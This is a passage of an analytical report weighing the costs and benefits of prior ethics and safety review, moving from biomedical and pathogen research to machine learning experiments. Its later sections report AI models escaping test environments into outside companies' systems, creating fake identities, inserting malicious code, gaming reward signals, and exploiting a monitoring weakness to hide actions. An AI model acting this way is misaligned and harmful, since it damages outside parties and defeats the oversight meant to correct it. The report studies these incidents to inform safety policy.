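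Some committees miss serious problems. *Decision Letters from a Kyrgyz Research Ethics Committee (2018–2022)* examined 138 letters and found that the committee often failed to flag critical ethical deficiencies. The committee also had no lay members, although its own procedures required them.

Much of the useful checking may not need a committee meeting. *Can an ethics officer role reduce delays in research ethics approval?* describes a British project in which ethics officers read 100 applications before the committee did. They found problems in 87, most often with confidentiality, study design or consent documents. The officers found an average of 3.2 problems in applications the committee later approved and 6.9 in those it rejected, so the two were noticing some of the same weaknesses. An officer can send comments as soon as an application arrives.

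### Harm that nobody counts

A count of deaths and injuries in research would be better evidence than letters, but Rosenfeld (2020), in *Managing What You Can't Measure*, points out that no system records how often research harms people. In the later book *From Oversight to Overkill*, Whitney could name only five people who had died unexpectedly from research in 25 years, though there were probably others whose deaths never became widely known. Trials that give new drugs to healthy volunteers also seem fairly safe. According to *Advancing Ethics and Policy for Healthy‐Volunteer Research through a Model‐Organism Framework*, most of the harm is mild and brief, though there have been tragedies.

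The low death toll could mean that boards have little to prevent, as critics argue, but it could equally mean that review works, since these studies had all passed it. Comparing them with unreviewed research could settle the question, but hardly anyone has done so. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* (Nicholls, Hayes and colleagues, 2015) found 198 studies of ethics review, none of which was a controlled trial of its procedures. Sixteen discussed the quality or effectiveness of boards' decisions without defining either in a measurable way. Three-quarters of the 198 looked at administrative processes, while only seven studied the people review is supposed to protect.

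GAO reported in 2023 that the US agencies overseeing review boards had never assessed how well the boards protect people, partly because no validated measure exists. The methods it suggested included peer audits, participant surveys and mock protocols. Officials then held meetings on the subject, and GAO marked its recommendation as implemented, although the health department had not adopted any new method.

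At one of those meetings, SACHRP (2023), the health department's advisory committee on human research, proposed defining a good board as one whose well-trained members deliberate carefully, protect participants and don't overburden researchers. This mostly describes how a board behaves, and a board could meet much of it without preventing any harm. The committee acknowledged that inspections, accreditation and training are only proxies for effectiveness, and it asked for grants to develop better measures.

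Those grants now look unlikely. Steinbrook (2025) reports in *Outrage of the Month* that the government disbanded the advisory committee in spring 2025 and cut the office that oversees the boards to about 10 people, compared with about 40 at full staffing. Mock protocols would be a cheap place to start. If an auditor planted known hazards in realistic applications, the share that boards caught would roughly measure how much harm they can prevent, and the dates would show how long review took.

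### Recombinant DNA and the accidents that did not happen

No known epidemic came from recombinant DNA research. Supporters and opponents of the early rules both cite this in their favour, since it could mean either that containment worked or that there was never anything to contain.

Later events support the opponents' view of the risk. Laboratories went on to do far more of this work under much lighter rules, and the feared disasters still didn't happen, so strict containment can't have been the only thing preventing them. But that doesn't show the caution was a mistake, because a precaution can be worth taking even if the harm never comes. In his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, Walters puts the whole setback at two or three years at most and accepts that the research turned out to pose no unique danger. He points out, however, that scientists in 1973 or 1975 had no firm basis for estimating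 the risk, while they knew well that microbes and tumour viruses could harm laboratory workers.

A clean record also provides only limited evidence about the risk of rare disasters. After *n* laboratory-years without an accident, statisticians can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only a yearly risk per laboratory above about 3/*n*. After 3,000 laboratory-years, that risk could still be as high as one in a thousand, which would be tolerable if an accident infected one technician but alarming if it started a pandemic.

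### Dangerous pathogens and the break-even risk

Scientists' published estimates of the risk from the most dangerous flu experiments differ enormously. In 2014 Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby used US records from high-containment laboratories, which showed about two accidental infections per 1,000 laboratory-years. They estimated a 5 to 60 percent chance that an infection with a transmissible new flu virus would spread around the world. Multiplying the two gave a 0.01 to 0.1 percent chance of a pandemic for each year that a laboratory did such work. They estimated the expected toll at 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year.

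Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, who had led one of the disputed ferret studies, replied that the risk at average laboratories was a poor guide to the risk at his own. His staff were vaccinated against H5N1 and handled infected animals in sealed cabinets, among other precautions. Given these precautions, he expected an accident of this kind less than once in 33 billion years.

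A laboratory with extra safeguards should have fewer infections than average, as Fouchier argues, but his number is still hard to believe. He multiplies together the small chances that each safeguard fails, which is valid only if the failures are independent. One badly trained or exhausted worker can defeat several safeguards at once. The weakness of Lipsitch and Inglesby's figure is that it rests on a handful of infections, mostly with microbes that don't spread like flu.

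A break-even calculation shows how much this disagreement matters. Suppose a project has a chance *s* of producing a result that would save *B* lives a year, and review delays it by *d* years. The expected cost of the delay is *sBd* lives. Now suppose the project runs for *T* years with a yearly probability *p* of a major accident that would kill *D* people, and review prevents a fraction *f* of such accidents. The expected benefit is *pTfD* lives. Review pays for itself when *p* is greater than

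*sBd* / (*TfD*).

If a three-year project has a one in ten chance of saving 1,000 lives a year, a delay of 90 days, the review time that the 2026 US policy aims for, would lose about 25 lives on average. If an accident would kill a million people and review prevents half of all accidents, review saves as many lives as the delay loses when the risk of an accident without review is about 1 in 60,000 a year. All of these inputs except the 90 days are illustrative.

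Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate, 1 in 10,000, is six times the break-even risk, so by their estimate the review is clearly worth the delay. The pandemics they consider would also kill far more than a million people, which would lower the break-even risk further. Fouchier's estimate is about 500,000 times too small to justify the delay. The estimates differ so widely that it hardly matters whether the board takes 90 days or 60.

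A long pause is harder to justify. If the project waited 38 months, the length of the 2014 funding pause, and gained the same protection, the break-even risk would rise to about 1 in 4,700. That is within Lipsitch and Inglesby's range, so the prevented harm would outweigh the delay at their higher estimates. At their lowest, it would do so only if the accident killed considerably more than a million people.

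The least certain input is *f*, the share of accidents that review prevents, because nobody has measured it. If *f* were 1 percent, even the 90-day review would break even only at a risk of at least about 1 in 1,200 a year, close to the top of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range. If a review changes nothing, *f* is zero and no level of risk justifies the delay. The value of *B* is also disputed. Scientists who think these experiments help prepare for a natural pandemic would set it much higher than Lipsitch, who thinks the experiments have contributed almost nothing.

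### Surveys and ordinary trials

Most surveys pose no risk of death, so the harm to weigh against a researcher's lost weeks is a participant's distress or embarrassment. In the 1976 survey of US projects, about one in 680 reported a harmful or embarrassing breach of confidentiality. If review prevented breaches at that rate and each project waited a month for approval, preventing one breach would take about 57 years of combined waiting. If boards stopped nine breaches for each one that got through, the wait per breach prevented would fall to under seven years. Even then, a data security rule that researchers could follow without waiting would probably be better.

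Surveys about violence or trauma are less clear-cut, because the questions themselves could upset people. *Perceptions and Experiences of Research Participants on Gender-Based Violence Community Based Survey* notes that little is known about whether taking part harms or helps people with such histories, so boards rely on personal experience and guesswork. They would learn more from a short follow-up questionnaire in approved studies than from another round of revisions.

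Whether review of an ordinary trial prevents more harm than the delay causes depends mainly on how promising the treatment is. If a trial has a one in ten chance of saving 1,000 lives a year, a 30-day delay causes about eight expected deaths. Review would have to prevent as many among the participants to make up for that, which is implausible in most trials. If the expected benefit is a hundred times smaller, review has to prevent only about one death in every 12 trials. It could plausibly do that for risky new gene therapies, given that Jesse Gelsinger died in a gene therapy trial, but not for comparisons of two familiar drugs.

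This leaves out the chance that reviewers improve the science. In one of the British letters, reviewers criticized a study that had only a 45 percent chance of detecting a real effect. Suppose the treatment works and would save 1,000 lives a year, and the committee's comments lead to a larger trial with a 90 percent chance of detecting the effect. If a missed effect takes another two years to find, the larger trial would save 900 lives on average, while delaying the treatment by 30 days would lose about 80. One such correction would offset about 11 delays, though the gain would shrink if the larger trial took longer to recruit.

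The best argument for reviewing ordinary trials may be that committees interfere with the science, though critics of "ethics creep" like that argument least. It applies only where committees do this well. *Flying Blind* reports that American board members have consistently told interviewers that they don't evaluate scientific merit systematically, and some feel unqualified to do so. If that is typical, American patients get less from review than British patients do for the same wait. Expert reviewers at the funding agency could also catch a weak design before the application reaches an ethics committee.

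### Public trust

Defenders of review also argue that it keeps the public willing to fund and take part in research. Walters thinks the biologists who raised the alarm in the 1970s, before anyone had been hurt, gave people more confidence that scientists would be honest about later risks. He contrasts them with officials who gave overly optimistic assurances about the blood supply early in the AIDS epidemic and about beef during the mad cow crisis.

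The contrast is persuasive, but Walters offers no measurements, and the events of the time are ambiguous. The Cambridge dispute, more than a dozen bills in Congress and several local bans followed the warnings, so openness seems to have alarmed people at first. It may have reassured them later, since none of the bills passed and NIH relaxed its rules without much protest.

Evidence about human-subjects review is no better. The advisory committee, since disbanded, listed public trust among the subjects that still needed study. Whitney cites a survey of 144 research participants, most of whom described the consent form as a way to protect the scientist and the institution from liability. The form is the most visible product of review, and if people see it that way, it can't be doing much for their trust.

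The argument for review would be strongest if it prevented scandals that shut down whole fields. But a seven-month halt like the 1974 moratorium, once every 20 years, delays a field by an average of only 11 days a year. A review system that slows the whole field by more than that would need another justification, unless the scandals it prevents would do much longer-lasting damage. They might, because a frightened legislature can pass a law that lasts for decades. People are also more likely to trust a review they can watch, such as the RAC's public meetings, than a private one.

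## Whether these figures apply to machine learning experiments

The biomedical record contains approval times in days and a method for estimating how much research was lost to them. The method applies to machine learning experiments much better than the approval times do. A machine learning experiment is usually either a training run, in which computers adjust a model until it does better at some task, or an evaluation, in which researchers test what a model can do. In an agent evaluation, the model can also act on other systems, writing and running programs for hours without a person directing each step.

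### Short runs, long runs and chains

Under the cycle-time formula, a chain of dependent experiments takes 1 + *d*/*T* times as long if each experiment takes *T* days and must first wait *d* days for review. The table shows the results for waits of seven days (the average on Britain's pandemic fast track) and 77 days (the average for full ethics review in New South Wales).

| Length of each experiment | With a 7-day review | With a 77-day review |
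|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 4.5 times as long | 39.5 times as long |
| 14 days | 1.5 times | 6.5 times |
| 90 days | 1.08 times | 1.86 times |
| 3 years | 1.01 times | 1.07 times |

A researcher who could finish 182 two-day experiments in a year would finish 40 with a seven-day review before each one, and four with a 77-day review. A seven-day review would add only about 8 percent to the time needed for a 90-day training run. The percentages from drug trials therefore greatly understate the slowdown for short experiments that each need their own approval.

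Experiments don't each need a separate approval. If a single seven-day approval covers 45 two-day experiments in a row, the loss falls back to 8 percent. Much machine learning work also isn't sequential. Researchers often train many versions of a model with different settings and compare them, and they could submit the whole batch as one application. The formula overstates the loss for that work because the batch waits only once.

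A laboratory can also run other projects on its computers while one waits for approval. But a project that waits seven days before each two-day experiment uses the computers only two days in nine, so the laboratory would need four and a half times as many projects to keep them busy.

The number of items to review can matter more than the time each one takes. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had this problem in spring 2026 with its reinforcement learning (RL) environments. In RL, a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results, and an environment consists of the tasks, tools and scoring. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an automated system that checked every environment before and during training and passed doubtful ones to a person. By spring, the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them.

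When doubtful environments arrive faster than reviewers can settle them, the wait has no stable average. If 60 arrive each day and reviewers can settle 50, the backlog after a month is 300, or six days' work, and it keeps growing. Biomedical approval times would understate the delay here because most come from committees that saw at most a few hundred applications a year.

In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt the review process. Every environment that needed fixing then had to pass a new certification before it could enter another training run. This is a fairly pure case of prior review, though within one company. Anthropic flagged more than 10 percent of the environments for faults that included broken tasks and rewards a model could win by cheating. It does not report how long a certification took, so the formula cannot be applied.

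### Stanford's review of AI grants

Since 2020, Stanford University has required some AI researchers to pass a review before they receive their grant money. Its Ethics and Society Review covers harm to society at large, which the Common Rule excludes from ethics boards' reviews. Applicants write a short statement of what their project could do to society, or to groups within it, and how they would reduce the risk. The funder judges the proposals on merit and sends only those it wants to fund to a panel of faculty from several fields. The panel comments, the researchers reply in writing, and the funder releases the grant when the process is complete.

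The exchange with the panel takes one to two weeks, according to Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review*. Two weeks would add about 4 percent to a one-year project. Writing the statement takes additional time, but some of the wait probably overlaps with ordinary grant paperwork.

Stanford HAI (2024), the university's institute for AI research, reported that by November 2024 the panel had reviewed more than 160 proposals from over 250 researchers, worth over $67 million. The institute had tied its own grants to the review. Among the institute's projects, the panel most often raised concerns about bias, in 80 percent, and deliberate misuse, in 61 percent.

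In one case, researchers planned a program to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic. While filling in the statement, they realized that someone could use the program to design poisons. They promised to publicize its intended uses and monitor its use, but the panel pressed them to do more. They consulted federal policymakers and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate, and came back to the panel for help. The researchers spotted the main danger themselves, so a form with good questions might have produced part of the benefit without any wait.

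Researchers seemed to like the process. In a first-year survey, all were willing to submit future projects, and 58 percent felt it had influenced their design. The margins of error are consistent with a sample of about 26 people, 15 of whom reported an influence. People who hope for another grant from the same programme have a reason to answer favourably, and the changes they reported did not necessarily make their designs safer.

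The Stanford figures suggest that reviewing an AI project once, before it starts, adds little burden. They are much less informative about reviewing individual training runs, because a researcher with a grant can run hundreds of experiments without going back to the panel. Stanford HAI also acknowledges that the extra questions take reviewers' time and require expertise, and a company reviewing thousands of runs would need much more of both.

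### Experiments that reached outsiders

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that in July 2026, models OpenAI was testing broke out of a controlled environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and four other services. At the end of that month, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real systems from an outside evaluator's test environment that was mistakenly connected to the internet.

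Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute then documented 19 unsanctioned actions by the two companies' models during its own cyber tests. The models tried to create fake online identities and insert malicious code into an open-source project. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that by late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents.

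The machine learning experiments had no enrolled participants. Reviewers would have no consent forms to correct and no hospitals to authorize, so a review would probably take less time than human-subjects approval. But almost every day of review would delay the experiment by a day, because a two-day training run, unlike many drug trials, has no five-month contract negotiation to wait for anyway.

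The victims of the July break-in had not agreed to take part in an experiment, and a consent form would not have protected them. Biosafety review is therefore a closer comparison than human-subjects review, but there are hardly any figures on how long biosafety approval takes.

Grace's 2015 study of Asilomar compared recombinant DNA with AI. She judged the biological risk probably less novel, because laboratories already had experience with dangerous microbes, but not clearly simpler to evaluate. She also found that most of the precautions, with the main exception of laboratory containment, were useful only if the feared risk was real. The danger from AI was mostly in the future when she wrote, but reviewers in 2026 can study break-ins that have already happened. The biologists of 1975 had no examples of the kind of accident they feared.

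### What the 2026 pauses cost

Both companies stopped some of their own work after the summer's incidents, and OpenAI stopped again in September.

| Company | Work that stopped | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, from April | Changes to production RL environments | About a month |
| OpenAI, summer | RL training on its latest models intended for deployment | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, summer | Its largest planned RL run | Until August 28 |
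| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk RL environments for unreleased models | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Training of its most capable models | 11 days |

OpenAI didn't say how much the summer halt cost, but its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) refers to "great cost and delays to frontier research". Immediately after the break-in, the company stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then decided workload by workload what could resume. According to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said that researchers could not proceed until their training runs met the new requirements, however long that took.

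The hold on the largest run lasted at least ten days, since it was in force on August 18, and less than two months, since it followed the July incident. When that run restarted, OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs, according to *Path to Astra* (2026), its report on the model it was then preparing for release. By the cycle-time formula, short experiments should go first, because the same wait slows them proportionally more, but a company may reasonably put its most valuable run first.

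At Anthropic, the pause in training environments was plausibly much more disruptive than the pause in cyber evaluations, as the blog post *Anthropic Has Some Alignment Problems* argues. Each stage of training builds on the one before, while evaluators can often test a saved model later.

OpenAI's two halts to training lasted two weeks and 11 days, or 25 days in total. As a rough comparison, a company that trained models in consecutive 90-day runs and waited seven days for approval before each would lose about 26 days a year. Review that prevented both halts would therefore save almost as much time as it took, even without counting the harm to Hugging Face.

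Pre-approval might not have prevented both incidents. In July the models escaped through an unknown flaw, which a reviewer reading the plan would probably have missed. In September a configuration error gave a research model limited internet access, which a check beforehand could have caught. The two halts also covered somewhat different work, so the totals match partly by luck.

Still, all these halts were far shorter than the 38-month US pause on gain-of-function funding. A company that stops its own training loses money every day and can move its staff to the problem. In the spring, Anthropic reassigned roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet criteria set by the company before returning to its old work. The officials who imposed the pathogen pauses had no such incentive to end them quickly.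 Figures from government pauses are therefore likely to overstate the delay from a halt that a laboratory controls, though the laboratory may also end its halt too soon.

### Stage reviews and safety cases

OpenAI has since made review a regular part of development. It said in a September policy statement that Astra had to pass an alignment evaluation, a test of whether the model behaves as intended, before wider use inside the company. By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The company's Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board can oversee them.

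OpenAI has also introduced safety cases and asks for stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given setting. The method comes from industries where failures can kill people. The company says its new requirements slow releases, and it has held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

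Reviewing a safety case before a long training run would be among the smaller delays in the cycle-time table, as long as reviewers read the case within a week or so. But the developer has to write it first, and a measurement that starts at submission would leave out that time, just as European approval times leave out the months that sponsors spend preparing an application. Some of the writing could overlap with preparations for the run. If the argument depends on evidence from smaller runs, though, the developer has to finish those before it can complete the case.

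### Stopping a run and reading the log

A machine learning team can often go back to a saved version of the model, whereas doctors who stop a drug trial can't undo the doses that patients have already taken. In February, Anthropic noticed that a model in training, Mythos Preview, was addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that had never mentioned one. It was also adding excessive disclaimers because they earned a reward meant for honesty. The team changed the environments and resumed from an earlier version, discarding three days of training, which would be about 3 percent of a 90-day run.

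Computers also record nearly everything an agent does, and software can check the record while the experiment runs. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the July break-in through its newer monitoring system. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they got into Hugging Face. It flagged the September incident live within 15 minutes, and a person began to look at it three minutes later.

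Biosafety rules already let researchers start some low-risk work as soon as they give notice, without waiting for approval. Fast monitoring would make this option safer for machine learning than for most biology, so biomedical approval times would overstate how long machine learning experiments must wait to be safe.

Restoring an earlier model doesn't undo a break-in at another company. Monitoring can also fail. In a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems, two safety research groups, METR and Redwood Research, found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions. OpenAI told the groups that it had since patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. Someone was investigating the September incident within 18 minutes, but the pause still lasted 11 days while OpenAI looked for other ways out and closed them, according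 to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

Monitoring can also delay experiments. OpenAI estimates that it takes extra computing equal to about 20 percent of that used for the inference being monitored. Inference means running a model to produce answers or actions. If inference used all the computing in a 90-day run and the company had no spare machines, monitoring would add 18 days, more than twice as much as a seven-day review. On a two-day experiment it would add less than ten hours. The delay from monitoring grows with the length of the run, while the delay from a review stays roughly fixed, and on these assumptions they are equal at 35 days. Training also uses computing for things other than inference, so monitoring would probably still add less delay than a review on runs somewhat longer than that.

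### What reviewers can foresee

Reviewers of pathogen research and reviewers of AI often can't predict what an experiment will produce. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that failed in new ways once staff began to use it, which the company's existing tests had not captured. The company withdrew access, wrote new tests based on those failures, and then let a limited group use the model again.

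At Anthropic, automated monitors correctly flagged some flawed training environments, but human reviewers dismissed the flags as false alarms, so the environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

Surprises like these cause delays after approval, because a study that behaves unexpectedly may have to stop and go back to the reviewers. Initial approval times don't include that second wait, so in this respect the biomedical figures understate the delay.

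Containment is easier to check than future behaviour because someone can test it. Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to confirm, before every cyber evaluation, that the test environment has no internet connection unless the test requires one. It also wants them to have the model try to escape first, under close supervision and with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. OpenAI had teams of agents attack its own research systems, and they found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. A committee reading a written plan would have been very unlikely to find the Brotli flaw.

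Some experiments that sound reckless also provide the best evidence on the risk. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which models had cheated or could cheat. It then tested the model in simulations where another model generated the response to every action, so the tested model could not damage anything real. The model tended to break out of its simulated test environment and attack the simulated systems around it. None of several released Claude models misbehaved as badly in the cyber simulations.

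The polyoma experiment played a similar role in the 1970s, but it needed a scarce P4 laboratory and took years to produce an answer. A simulated internet is much easier to provide, so equivalent AI experiments should face shorter delays than that kind of biology did. The companies also seem to have avoided one mistake of the NIH Guidelines, which gave no priority to experiments that could measure the danger. OpenAI put safety and alignment research first when it moved its work to more secure systems.

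### Competition between companies

A review that applies to one company can delay that company more than it delays the field. If the leading company must wait for approval and its closest rival doesn't, the field's most advanced result is delayed by the length of the wait or by the leader's head start, whichever is shorter. With a 90-day wait and a rival 20 days behind, that result arrives 20 days late, and the leader falls behind its rival. Figures from a single institution would therefore overstate the loss to the field and understate how much the company wants to avoid the review.

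If everyone must wait for review, the field loses all 90 days, but nobody gains on a rival by skipping it. The recombinant DNA moratorium came close to this, since scientists everywhere seem to have observed it. Anthropic distinguishes pacing within a company, where managers choose safety over speed, from pacing across the industry, and says the world would benefit from a lawful and verifiable way to coordinate pacing across the industry.

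The summer's pauses were of the first kind. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, took OpenAI's pause as a good sign. She sees pacing as allowing enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, not imposing a fixed delay. But Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) points out that how long such efforts last will depend partly on market pressure. A company might accept a seven-week wait that everybody shares more easily than a two-week wait it faces alone. Biomedical approval times can't capture this, because they record how long applicants waited and not what their rivals did meanwhile.

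### Review by software

Automated review could shorten the wait more than anything hospitals have tried. Suppose each experiment takes two days, and software approves 90 percent of them immediately and sends the other 10 percent to people who take seven days. The average wait is 0.7 days, so a series of experiments run one after another takes 1.35 times as long as it would without review, compared with 4.5 times if people reviewed every experiment. Biomedical figures would then greatly overstate the delay.

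Anthropic's experience suggests that the last 10 percent is the hard part. Its software could examine every environment, but people had to settle the doubtful cases, and there were too many. In the summer Anthropic paused higher-risk environments again, and at the end of August some were still waiting for human review. Faster software doesn't shorten that queue unless it also flags fewer doubtful cases.

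If training rewards a model for getting past a software reviewer, the model may learn to evade the reviewer instead of behaving well, a problem that human committees don't have. Anthropic says it modified the classifier in its training environments to avoid giving the model that incentive. The problem is smaller when what is being reviewed can't learn from the reviewer. For example, RAND intends its proposed criteria for dangerous pathogen research to help both experts and AI systems assess proposals.

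### A warning or a reassurance

People who oppose prior review of AI work can point out that medical rules spread to questionnaires, that NIH was slow to relax containment rules, and that both pauses in pathogen research lasted longer than planned. Machine learning experiments are shorter and far more numerous, so the same mistakes would slow the field more.

Supporters of a narrow rule can respond that the RAC's later, selective reviews and the 2017 pathogen framework did not cover most laboratories. They can add that a seven-day review would add only about 8 percent to the time needed for a 90-day training run.

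Both sides can accept all of this, but they disagree about whether a narrow rule would stay narrow. Past rules expanded where institutions feared punishment for leaving something out, as opponents would expect, but stayed narrow where they named a small class of work that people could recognize in advance. The length of a training run is easy to plan and measure, and certainly easier to predict than whether a virus will become more transmissible.

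But the runs that review would slow least may not be the ones that endanger outsiders. The July break-in and Anthropic's three incidents all happened during evaluations, so a rule that covered only long training runs would not have applied to them. Evaluations can be short, and companies repeat them thousands of times, so a separate seven-day review of every agent evaluation could make some work take several times as long. The low figure of 8 percent applies to dangerous evaluations only if one approval covers a long series of them, and the biomedical record can't show whether reviewers could safely approve so many at once.
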